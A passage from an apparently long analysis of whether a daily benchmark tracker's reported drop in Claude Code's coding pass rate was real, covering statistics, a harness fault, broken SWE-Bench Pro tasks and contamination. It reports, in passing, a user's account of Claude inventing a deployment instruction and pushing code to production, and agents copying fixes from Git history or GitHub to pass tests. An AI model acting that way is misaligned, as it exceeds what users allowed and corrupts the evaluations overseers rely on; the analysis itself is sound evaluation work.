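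A few repeated runs also give a poor estimate of the scatter. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced an early coding harness of that name, reports six runs of GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged from 17.33% to 18.67%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, while the coin model predicts 2.2. The agent solved an average of 17.9% of tasks in one attempt and 23.9% in at least one of two attempts. The difference between those two figures equals the average variance of a single attempt at a task, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the full score. The six scores were therefore probably close together partly by luck.

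Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that results for each task give a far more accurate estimate of this variation than final scores alone. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, variance estimates made from final scores were about 500 times as variable as those made from the results for each question. Marginlab's fixed daily routine would make the more accurate estimate easy if Marginlab published which tasks passed each day.

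### A change in the score or a change in coding ability

Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from an agent giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. The two kinds add up to the total noise. Wang credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which gives statistical guidance for testing language models, with applying this distinction to language models and recommending several answers per question.

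Which noise matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that Claude Code now does worse on Marginlab's 50 tasks, only prediction noise matters, and the small standard errors for a fixed task set are correct. Most readers took away the broader claim that Claude Code had become worse at programming. For that claim, the choice of tasks is also a source of noise, which running the same 50 tasks more often does not reduce.

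On a fixed set of 50 tasks, 4.1 points equals about two tasks. If Claude Code went from always solving two tasks to never solving them, with no change on the other 48, the pass rate would fall by four points and stay there. A test on those 50 tasks would soon detect the change beyond doubt. But as a measure of programming in general, the four-point drop would have a standard error of 2.8 points, which is compatible with no general decline. A drop of the same size spread over twenty tasks would be much better evidence of a general decline. The totals that Marginlab displayed can't be used to tell these cases apart.

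Wang recommends paired comparisons, which take the difference between two sets of results on each task and then average those differences. On HumanEval, an older test with 164 programming problems, a model scoring about 50% has to beat a rival by about 11 points for the gap to be significant when only total scores are compared. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. If Marginlab's tasks recurred, it could have improved its test in the same way by comparing each task's results in the baseline period with its results afterwards.

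### When all the trials in a day share the same luck

Both the coin model and the fixed-task model assume that trials are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. But trials on the same day share a version of Claude Code, a test machine and the state of Anthropic's servers. Anything that changes results for a whole day affects up to 50 trials together, and the 655 trials then provide less information than 655 independent trials would.

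Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* shows that the test machine alone can change scores substantially. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the gap between the best-equipped and worst-equipped set-ups reached 6 points. Marginlab presumably kept its equipment constant, which would avoid most of this effect, but it could not control Anthropic's side. The commenter antirez suggested that Anthropic might be testing different versions of the model on different customers. Another, samusiam, replied that a tester would then need several accounts on several machines to average out the differences.

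The thirty-day window holds about thirteen full runs. If conditions normally shifted a whole day's pass rate up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error in the coin model would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would reach 2.4, and the p-value against a known baseline would be 0.08. The same 5-point shifts have a proportionally larger effect with a fixed task set, because its standard error is smaller to begin with. That error would rise from 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the p-value would rise to about 0.01. More trials per day would do little to reduce this noise, which shrinks only with more days.

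### Checking three windows every day

A 5% threshold limits false alarms for a single test planned in advance, but Marginlab tests three windows and updates them every day. In the thread on frontpage, the commenter zacmps suggested that Marginlab should correct for these multiple comparisons.

By the reconstructed thresholds, an unchanged agent would set off the one-day alarm on 3.3% of days, the seven-day alarm on 4.2% and the thirty-day alarm on 4.5%. The chance that at least one goes off on a given day is no more than 12%, and lower in practice because the windows overlap. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each window would need a p-value of 1.7% or less. The thirty-day drop, with a one-sided p-value of about 1.9%, would narrowly fail. Bonferroni's correction is too strict for overlapping windows,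 so this does not show that the drop was due to chance, but it does show that the evidence against chance was marginal.

Testing every day raises the chance of a false alarm. An unchanged agent would have about a 35% chance of setting off the one-day alarm at least once in thirteen full runs, and a 63% chance in thirty. Results over the longer windows change more slowly, so their alarms cluster together, but repeated testing still makes a false alarm more likely. If Marginlab had applied an ordinary two-sided 5% test to the running total after each of thirteen runs, it would have had about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm.

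In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. Li monitored an AI judge, a model that scores another model's answers, by comparing its scores with fixed human ratings. An ordinary test on a rolling window, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams that did contain a change, 16 of the test's 60 detections came before the change. Marginlab tests once a day, not after every trial, so its false-alarm rate should be well below Li's.

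*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a stopping rule, in which the monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence and raises an alarm the first time that measure crosses a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor sets the threshold by working out how often the measure would cross it if the system had not changed. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

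Li's version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the pass rate is still 58%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. Marginlab could therefore check the total every day, or after every trial, and report a drop once it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

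Marginlab's totals are enough for a rough version of this game. A gambler who bets that the true rate is 54% multiplies the stake by 46/42 after each failure and by 54/58 after each pass. After 302 failures and 353 passes, the $1 has become about $9.50. Betting on any other single rate throughout would not have earned more. The stake could have been higher earlier in the month, depending on the order of the results, but by 29 January it was less than half of what this stricter test requires. This calculation uses the coin model and a fixed baseline. With a fixed set of tasks, the gambler could bet on each task separately and might do considerably better.

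*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence in a similar way. It sends a model 800 very short requests at a time and checks whether the mix of answers has changed since a reference day. In trials, it detected most deliberate changes at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper cites Marginlab's tracker as complementary work and notes that tests of specific abilities are expensive to run often.

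### How many trials would have been enough

A test can also miss a real decline. Its power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If Claude Code's true pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54%, then by the reconstructed thresholds Marginlab's one-day window would have flagged the drop 10% of the time, its seven-day window 33% and its thirty-day window 65%. The shorter windows' failure to flag a drop in January was therefore little evidence against a decline.

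A test with low power also tends to overestimate the drops it flags. With a 3.4-point threshold, Marginlab would flag a real two-point decline only when chance made it look much larger. The reported 4.1-point drop may therefore be an overestimate.

A two-sided test needs about 1,200 trials to detect a four-point drop from a known baseline with 80% power, or 24 full days of Marginlab's routine testing. If the baseline is also an estimate, the baseline and the comparison period each need about 2,400 trials, or 48 days. Those 4,800 trials would cost roughly $10,000 to $14,000 at API prices, based on the developer's estimate of $2 to $3 per trial.

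Using a fixed set of tasks reduces the number of trials needed. In the example with ten borderline tasks, about 250 trials would be enough if the baseline is known, and about 500 on each side if it is not. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, those numbers rise to about 550 and 1,100. Their own guidance, which is for full runs of 500 tasks, is that at median variation a researcher needs nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

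With 1,500 trials a day, thirty times its daily run, Marginlab would detect a four-point drop from a known baseline within a single day nearly 90% of the time. That is a good target for a daily alarm. A commenter called swyx took the SWE-bench co-author's advice to mean that Marginlab needed at least thirty times as many samples for any significant conclusion, but pooling thirty ordinary days would also give 1,500 trials, so Marginlab could learn something without larger daily runs if it waited a month.

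### What the alarm supports

The table gives the two-sided p-value of the 4.1-point drop for different baselines and amounts of variation. The middle column assumes a fixed task set on which Claude Code varied as much as the median agent measured by Bjarnason and colleagues. All the figures assume that trials were independent and the data were checked only once, so daily swings and repeated checks would weaken every result.

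| Trials behind the 58% baseline | Fresh tasks each day (coin model) | Same tasks, median measured variation | Same tasks, only ten borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| So many that its error is negligible | 0.03 | 0.002 | Below 0.00001 |
| 655 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 250 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Marginlab's published test corresponds to the top-left cell, where the drop is narrowly significant. If Marginlab drew fresh tasks each day and measured its baseline over a few hundred trials, the alarm is very weak evidence of a real decline, because chance would produce a gap like this between two batches from the same agent roughly one time in four to eight. If the baseline came from a single day, the alarm is no evidence of a decline in any column.

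The tracker seems most likely to have used a fixed set of tasks and a baseline of several hundred trials, given how others describe it and how short its history was. If so, the p-value is probably between 0.001 and 0.1. That is a reasonable basis for suspecting that Claude Code did worse on these 50 tasks in January, and for running more trials to check. It is much weaker evidence of a general decline in programming ability, because two changed tasks could account for the whole drop.

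## Whether the harness fault of 26 to 28 January explains the drop

The harness fault that Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team acknowledged on Hacker News could explain only part of the drop, even if Claude Code really did worse on Marginlab's tasks in January. More than half of the missing passes come from trials that Marginlab ran before Anthropic introduced the fault. The fault could have caused the rest, and a few lost passes would have been enough to push the drop past Marginlab's threshold.

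### What Anthropic disclosed

Shihipar posted two comments, which frontpage preserves. In the first, Shihipar thanked people for reporting the problem, wrote that Anthropic had introduced a "harness issue" on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January "as soon as we found it", and advised users to update. In the second, asked about internal tests, Shihipar wrote that Anthropic has them but that harnesses are hard to evaluate, and that the team had added "some evals to catch this one in particular".

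Shihipar's reply implies a connection between the fault and Marginlab's drop, but Shihipar did not write that the fault had caused the drop or mention any comparison with Marginlab's results. Shihipar also did not disclose what had broken, how many customers the fault affected, or how much it lowered any score.

The commenter isaacdl asked what a "harness issue" was and what its impact had been. Varunsrinivas asked whether it had affected the order of prompts, retries or tool calls. Another user, sixhobbits, asked whether it explained a session in which Claude had made up an instruction to deploy some code, treated it as the user's, and pushed the code to a production server. Shihipar did not answer any of them. But the new tests imply that the fault had an effect that Anthropic could measure and that Anthropic's existing tests had missed.

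### How a harness fault lowers the pass rate

A fault in the harness can make an unchanged model fail, because the model can only work with what the harness sends it. Anthropic's *v2.1.23* (2026), the notes for its 29 January release, lists a fix for file searches that timed out. Claude Code had been "silently returning empty results" from these searches instead of reporting an error.

Suppose a task involves changing a function that three files use. Claude searches for the function's name, the search times out, and the harness returns an empty list. Claude would probably have searched again after an error message, but an empty list suggests that no other file uses the function. Claude changes one file, the other two stop working, and the hidden tests fail. Anthropic fixed this timeout bug the day after the rollback, so it was probably not the fault that Shihipar described.

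A harness can also discard information that the model still needs. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. If the summary omits one of the task's requirements, the agent may finish without meeting it. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), a release of 28 January fixed compaction that started too early on some models. One of the faults behind the complaints of spring 2026 also removed context. Willison (2026) recounts that it kept clearing Claude's older thinking, which made Claude seem forgetful.

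Small changes in the standing instructions can also affect performance. InfoQ (2026) reports that an April 2026 instruction to write less lowered quality by 3% in Anthropic's broader tests, although weeks of testing before release had shown no loss.

The only specific guess about January in the thread was about planning. Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything. The user xnorswap said Anthropic had changed the default choice at the approval step from "Proceed" to "Clear Context and Proceed", which discards the conversation and keeps the plan. Xnorswap had once chosen it by accident and lost a question that Claude had already asked but had not properly recorded in the plan. Claude also used more tokens searching the code again.

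Other users liked the change. Plexicle said that starting fresh from a finished plan almost always gave better results, and samusiam called it common practice. Xnorswap replied that on a codebase of more than two million lines, a plan never captured everything the agent had learned. Both views could be right for different projects, and Shihipar said this kind of trade-off makes harnesses hard to evaluate. But an automated test has nobody to approve a plan, so Marginlab may never have used this mode.

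Without knowing what broke on 26 January, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the fault reached Marginlab's trials. A problem in a menu or an editor extension would affect customers without affecting Marginlab's score. A problem in Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which is meant for scripts, could affect the score without affecting customers who use Claude Code interactively. A release of 28 January fixed one bug in that mode, involving answers that have to follow a set format.

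If the harness fault affected Marginlab's tests, the effect could have been large. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS found that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex's own harness than in one that offered only a command line. The gap ranged from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

### Where the missing passes fall

Claude Code passed about 27 fewer of its 655 trials than it would have at the 58% baseline. Marginlab's seven-day figures can be used to split this shortfall by date.

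| Trials | Number | Expected passes at 58% | Actual passes | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final seven days | 405 | 235 | 220 | 15 |
| Final seven days | 250 | 145 | 133 | 12 |
| All | 655 | 380 | 353 | 27 |

Marginlab last updated the page on 29 January, so the seven-day window probably ran from 23 to 29 January, or from 22 to 28 January if the run on the 29th had not finished. Either way, the window includes all three days of the fault. The 405 earlier trials all took place before 26 January, so the fault could have affected them only if it began several days earlier than Shihipar said.

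The pass rate in the earlier trials was 3.7 points below the baseline. If the true pass rate was 58%, chance would produce a shortfall at least that large about 7% of the time, so this shortfall is not significant on its own. The final week's shortfall has almost the same probability. Marginlab's alarm depended on combining two stretches of below-average results, only one of which the fault could have affected.

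### How large the effect would have to be

The fault could have affected up to three daily runs, or 150 trials. It could also have affected fewer, because Anthropic may have introduced it after the run of 26 January and removed it before the run of 28 January. Marginlab also may not have tested on every day of the fault, since the seven-day window contains only enough trials for five full runs.

The table shows how far the pass rate would have had to fall during the affected runs to account for different numbers of missing passes. The thirty-day result exceeded Marginlab's threshold by roughly five passes.

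| Affected runs | Fall needed for 5 missing passes | For the final week's 12 | For all 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (150 trials) | 3 points | 8 points | 18 points |
| Two (100 trials) | 5 points | 12 points | 27 points |
| One (50 trials) | 10 points | 24 points | 54 points |

An 18-point fall over three runs is very unlikely. Claude Code would have passed 40% of those trials, or 60 out of 150, and would have needed to pass 73 of the other 100 to reach the week's total of 133. An agent with a true pass rate of 58% would do that about one time in 600. Marginlab's last recorded day also had a pass rate of 50%. If that was 28 January, the other two days of the fault would have had to average 35% to bring the three-day rate down to 40%, and 35% is low enough to set off the one-day alarm. The commenter antirez, who was looking at the chart, described only small ups and downs.

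An 8-point fall fits much better. Three runs at 50% and two at 58% would give the 133 passes that Marginlab recorded that week, and 50% was also the rate on the last recorded day. But many other combinations of daily scores add up to 133. The last run may have taken place on 29 January, after the rollback. If so, the fault cannot explain that run's score, which was the lowest daily score Marginlab reported.

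These figures assume that Claude Code would have passed 58% of trials without the fault. The trials just before the fault are a better guide, since they don't depend on a baseline of unknown origin. Claude Code passed 54.3% of those earlier trials and 53.2% of the trials in the final week, a difference of 1.1 points. If the fault affected three of the week's five runs, the best estimate of its effect is a fall of about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 15, so Marginlab's totals are compatible with both a large fall and no effect.

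The fault could have triggered the alarm by lowering the pass rate by only 3 or 4 points over three runs. If it caused all 12 of the final week's missing passes, the thirty-day result without it would have been 365 passes, or 55.7%. That is 2.3 points below the baseline, within Marginlab's 3.4-point threshold.

The two periods of server errors on 28 January could have caused some of the same failures, but only if Marginlab's run overlapped with one of them. Anthropic had resolved the first by 11:50 UTC and says the second lasted from 13:41 to 14:12.

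### What the changelog records

Anthropic released 13 versions of Claude Code between 20 and 31 January. It did not mention a rollback or a loss of coding quality in any of the release notes from 27 January onwards. Anthropic does sometimes record reversals in its release notes. In April, for example, it listed the removal of a limit on retries that had "traded long waits for more outright failures" when its servers were overloaded.

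The changelog also has no release dated 26 January. Version 2.1.19 came out on 23 January and version 2.1.20 on 27 January, and the numbers are consecutive, so there was no unlisted version between them. Version 2.1.20 may have introduced the fault late on 26 January in California, when it was already 27 January elsewhere, and one of the two versions dated 28 January may have removed it. Shihipar's advice to update fits this. Marginlab's run of 26 January would then probably have been too early to be affected, leaving at most two affected runs. By the table above, the fault would have had to lower the score of each affected run by at least 12 points to explain the final week.

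Anthropic may instead have changed a setting remotely. A later changelog entry mentions GrowthBook, a service that lets a company switch features on or off without releasing a new version. A remote change could have taken effect on 26 January and reached only some customers, possibly not Marginlab.

The notes also show other harness changes that could explain the 15 earlier missing passes. On 20 January, Anthropic fixed a regression that had stopped users when the conversation filled about 65% of the available space, instead of the intended 98%. That limit could have kept an agent from finishing a long task. On 22 January, Anthropic added a new system for tracking tasks, and the next day it added a setting that let users keep the old one temporarily. Neither the regression nor the new task system is known to have affected Marginlab's score, but Marginlab always tested the latest release,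 so its thirty-day total combined results from many versions of the harness.

User complaints don't settle the dates either. In the Hacker News thread, one person said Claude had become noticeably worse over the previous week and gave two examples. Claude had suggested parsing a web address in a function that already did so, a mistake that could result from lost context. It had also recommended an option that Python offers for dataclasses but not for enums. The second mistake looks more like a lapse in the model's knowledge, which a harness fault would explain less readily, but a model can make such a mistake at any time.

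### Whether the pass rate recovered

If the fault had lowered Marginlab's score, the score should have risen after 28 January. Marginlab had little time to observe a rise, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Marginlab's policy was to test the best model available. Daily testing from 29 January to 4 February would have produced at most seven runs, or 350 trials. Their results are unclear, because the figures that drew attention to the tracker are from 29 January and the later version of the page covers Opus 4.6.

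A week of results might not have settled the matter anyway. Claude Code would pass about 203 of 350 trials at a 58% pass rate, and about 190 if it returned to its level before the fault, 54.3%. Chance alone typically moves the weekly total by about nine passes, so the two outcomes would often look alike. Even a rise from 50% during three affected runs to 58% over the following seven would have been only 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

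The thirty-day figure would have responded slowly to a repair because the January trials stayed in it. If the fault had gone and Claude Code had passed 58% of those 350 new trials, the thirty-day rate on 4 February would still have been about 55.3%, 2.7 points below the baseline. By the reconstructed method, that difference is right at the threshold for significance with so many trials. Marginlab could therefore still have reported a significant drop a week after a complete repair. The server errors that Anthropic recorded on 1 February would have had little effect, since they lasted only ten minutes.

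A higher score after the switch would not have shown a recovery. When CAIS tested both models in the same harness, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%. That 5.3-point difference is larger than the drop Marginlab had reported.

A direct comparison would have been more informative. While Opus 4.5 was still available, someone could have run it on Marginlab's tasks in a version of Claude Code from before 26 January and in the version suspected of containing the fault, alternating between them so that both ran under similar server conditions. If trials are independent, about 600 with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, and would cost $2,400 to $3,600 at the developer's estimate of $2 to $3 per trial. This would work only if the fault was in the released program, because reinstalling an old version would not restore a setting that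 Anthropic had changed remotely.

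## What the steady Codex result and the benchmark's own flaws imply

Claude Code's pass rate could also have fallen because of a fault in Marginlab's test. If a grading script had broken in mid-January, or the test machine had run short of memory, Claude Code would have failed more tasks without getting any worse. Marginlab's companion page for Codex, which tracked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, provides a partial check. It showed no significant change on 29 January.

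A commenter in the January thread linked to that page, wrote that Codex was "doing better" and asked why everyone was silent about it. The commenter gave no baseline or trial count. An agent can also do slightly worse without the change being significant.

### What a second agent can rule out

Codex and Claude Code use different models and harnesses, and run on different companies' servers. If Marginlab tested them in the same way, both used the same tasks, hidden tests and machine. A fault in anything they shared should have lowered both scores, while a fault at Anthropic should have lowered only Claude Code's.

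The Codex result is therefore evidence against a fault in the test, but Marginlab could easily have missed one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports a score of 55.6% for the model on SWE-Bench Pro, so Codex's baseline was plausibly close to Claude Code's 58%. If Codex had the same baseline and the same 655 trials, a shared fault that lowered both agents' pass rates by four points would have led Marginlab to flag a thirty-day decline in Codex about 65% of the time. With no fault, Marginlab would have flagged no decline about 95% of the time. The lack of a flagged decline is thus about 2.7 times as likely without a shared fault as with one. If a shared fault and a problem at Anthropic seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of a shared fault is now about 27%.

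Codex is also an imperfect control because OpenAI keeps changing it. An update that improved Codex in January could have hidden a fault in the test. Another commenter suggested running the same tasks on an open-weight model, which Marginlab could download and keep unchanged. If the harness and hardware also stayed the same, any lasting drift in scores would have to come from the tasks, the grading or the machine.

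### How far apart the two agents had to be

One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two agents behaved differently. With a threshold of 3.4 points, Codex could have fallen by 3 points without being flagged, and 655 trials are too few to distinguish a 3-point drop from a 4.1-point drop.

The proper test subtracts one agent's change from the other's. With fixed baselines, each change has a standard error of 1.93 points in the coin model, so their difference has a standard error of √(1.93² + 1.93²), or 2.73 points. A difference must be about 5.3 points to be significant at the usual level. Since Claude Code fell by 4.1 points, Codex would have had to rise by at least 1.2 for the difference to be significant.

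The table shows how much Codex's pass rate would have to change for the difference to be significant under other assumptions. The figures in the right-hand column apply if both agents repeated a fixed set of tasks and varied as much as the median agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

| Trials behind each baseline | Fresh tasks each day (coin model) | Same tasks, median measured variation |
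|---|---|---|
| So many that its error is negligible | A rise of 1.2 points or more | Anything better than a fall of 0.5 points |
| 655 | A rise of 3.5 points or more | A rise of 1.0 point or more |
| 250 | A rise of 6.1 points or more | A rise of 2.7 points or more |

If Codex had stayed perfectly level, it would have differed significantly from Claude Code only in the top-right cell. In the coin model with 655 baseline trials, it would have had to rise 3.5 points to differ significantly, slightly more than Marginlab's threshold. If Marginlab uses the same threshold for improvements as for declines, its page would have marked that rise as a significant change. Under those assumptions, Codex could not have both counted as steady and differed significantly from Claude Code.

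Subtracting Codex's results could also cancel conditions that affect both agents on the same day, but it adds Codex's own random variation to the comparison. Over thirteen runs, the subtraction reduces the total noise only if shared conditions make the daily pass rate vary with a standard deviation of more than about 7 points.

### Memory, time and missing trials

A fault in the test machine can also hurt one agent and spare another. Anthropic found an example in a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task that requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight memory limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. If the memory available on Marginlab's machine had dropped in January,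 an agent that installs the packages would have failed this kind of task, while one that uses the standard library would still have passed.

Anthropic tried six memory and processor settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. At the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut that to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut the error rate by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agents could now use methods that needed more memory than the limits had allowed.

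The same post describes an experiment closer to Marginlab's test. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each with different amounts of memory, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic does not give a significance test. If it ran all ten attempts at each memory setting, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 1.5 points in the coin model, and smaller in practice because the problems were the same. The effect is uncertain, although scores rose with each increase in memory, which is consistent with a real effect. Even if the 1.54-point gain is real, a fivefold change in memory would explain less than half of Claude Code's 4.1-point drop. But SWE-Bench Pro's larger projects may need more memory. CAIS gave each of its tasks 16 GB and eight processor cores.

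Time limits are a more likely problem for a daily tracker, because an agent's speed depends partly on its provider. CAIS stopped each attempt after 100 minutes. With any such limit, slow responses from Anthropic's servers would leave Claude less time to finish, and some attempts would fail even if its answers were as good as before. Codex would be unaffected. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day and thinks slower responses at busy times are probably why, but it has not measured the effect. It recommends running tests at several times and on several days.

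The harness can waste time as well. A commenter in the January thread complained that Claude Code 2.1 often froze, with the processor at full load, until the user forced it to close. An unattended test would probably record a freeze as a failure.

Missing trials could also distort the score. Even large companies have difficulty running every task in a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose Claude Code normally passed 29 of Marginlab's 50 tasks, or 58%, and then five tasks that it always passed stopped running. If Marginlab left them out, the score would become 24 out of 45, or 53.3%, a drop of 4.7 points with no change in the agent.

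This is unlikely because Marginlab's weekly and thirty-day totals are both close to multiples of a full run. Marginlab probably missed whole days, which would leave the mix of tasks almost unchanged.

### How SWE-Bench Pro's tasks go wrong

Problems can also come from the tasks themselves. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* from pairs of consecutive commits, the saved versions of a project. They used the later commit's changes to the test files as the hidden tests and its other changes as the reference solution. They excluded small edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

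Commit messages often leave out information that someone new to the project would need, so people rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements. The descriptions also include any function or class names that the tests depend on. Engineers also ran the tests on each reference solution several times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results.

Those repeated runs help a tracker by catching tests that pass and fail at random, which would add noise every day. But they cannot catch a test that depends on the date or an outside website, which might pass for months and then fail permanently. In a fixed set of 50 tasks, each such failure would take 2 points off the score of an agent that had always solved the task. If Codex had also been solving it, its score would fall by the same amount, so this is the kind of fault a second agent can best reveal.

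In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It reversed this advice after an audit, which it published in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The post appeared on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

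Some of the broken tasks reject correct work. In one, the description gives examples of a table of contents in which certain lines begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples exactly fails. Other descriptions omit something that the tests require, or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Some tasks have tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

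OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. But critics without that interest had found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, described an audit of 100 random tasks that relied at least partly on Claude for the analysis. It found that overly lenient tests were very common, and that some requirements included untested details. A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

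Models can pass some of the tasks classed as broken. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public set reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Its agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, which leaves 531, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Lenient tests account for at most about 30 of those passes. The model must have passed the others by guessing what the tests required, by remembering the solution or by finding it.

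### What broken tasks do to a tracker

A broken task distorts a ranking of models if it favours one model over another. A tracker compares an agent with its own past results, so a flaw that affects every run equally cannot create a decline. For example, a task that Claude Code can never pass lowers the baseline and every later score by the same amount.

An impossible task also cannot reveal a decline. If 15 of Marginlab's 50 tasks were impossible, a 58% pass rate would mean that Claude Code solved 29 of the other 35, or 83%. Only about 458 of the 655 trials could then have shown a change, and a 4.1-point drop across all 50 tasks would be a 5.9-point drop across the 35 solvable ones. Marginlab described its tasks as curated, so it may have removed some broken ones, but it chose the tasks before either audit appeared.

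Lenient tests also hide declines. The LessWrong post gives an example from the forum software NodeBB, where the task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address. The tests still supply an email address when they register a user, so an agent could ignore the main requirement and pass. If a harness fault had made Claude lose track of that requirement partway through, Marginlab would have recorded a success anyway.

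Tasks that an agent passes by luck or habit are more troublesome, because they can produce a decline with no loss of ability. Suppose the descriptions of four tasks leave a choice open, but the tests accept only one option, which Claude Code picks half the time. An update that changes its habits could make it pick a different option every time. It would then pass two fewer tasks a day on average, and its score would fall by 4 points.

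An improvement could even lower the score. In the table-of-contents task, an update that made Claude follow written examples more faithfully would turn an accidental pass into a failure. The LessWrong post describes a worse case in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's operator for "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark's tests predate the fix and require the wrong answer, so an agent that noticed and corrected the error would fail.

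Codex's steady result does little to rule out a drop caused by tests that check details missing from the task descriptions, because Codex has its own habits and would guess those details differently. Marginlab could find the affected tasks by publishing which ones changed from pass to fail and reading the failed solutions. If most of the new failures were correct programs that did not match the tests, the drop would be weak evidence of a decline in Claude Code's ability.

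### Answers that the agent can find or remember

An agent may also pass a task without solving it. Git, which stores a project's versions, keeps later commits even when someone restores the files to an earlier state. CAIS found that agents with access to a command line could search this history for the real fix, or download the corrected code from GitHub. Claude Code has command-line access too. CAIS prevented both methods by hiding the original history, giving the agent a fresh one with a single commit, and blocking GitHub's addresses. It warned that more capable models might find other ways.

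Other testers also took the problem seriously. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes changing the official test environment so that agents could not read answers in the Git logs. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the history.

If Marginlab left the history in place, copying could have raised its 58% baseline. A steady amount of copying would make the tracker less sensitive, since an agent that finds the answer needs little skill to use it. A change in the amount would move the score directly. For example, Claude Code's score would fall if an update made it search old commits less often, or if Marginlab removed the history partway through the month. Removing the history would lower Codex's score only if Codex had been copying too.

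Models can also reproduce answers they saw in training, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Opus 4.5, the model Marginlab tested. When prompted about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines that the fix had changed and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word. OpenAI also found some contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, but it was much rarer and less severe, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

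In September 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of those from private company code, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 41.8% and 15.7%. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of the companies' code. Memory of the public projects could also account for part of it, but the scores don't show how much each contributes.

Contamination could not by itself have caused a drop in January, because an unchanged Opus 4.5 would have had the same fixes memorized on 29 January as on 8 January. But it could have made a drop look smaller. An agent that has memorized a fix can skip much of the searching and reasoning, so it might still pass after a cut in reasoning effort that would make it fail an unfamiliar task. Claude Code has no memorized fixes for a private project, so someone using it on one could see a larger decline than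 Marginlab measured.

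## Whether Anthropic lowered quality to save computing power

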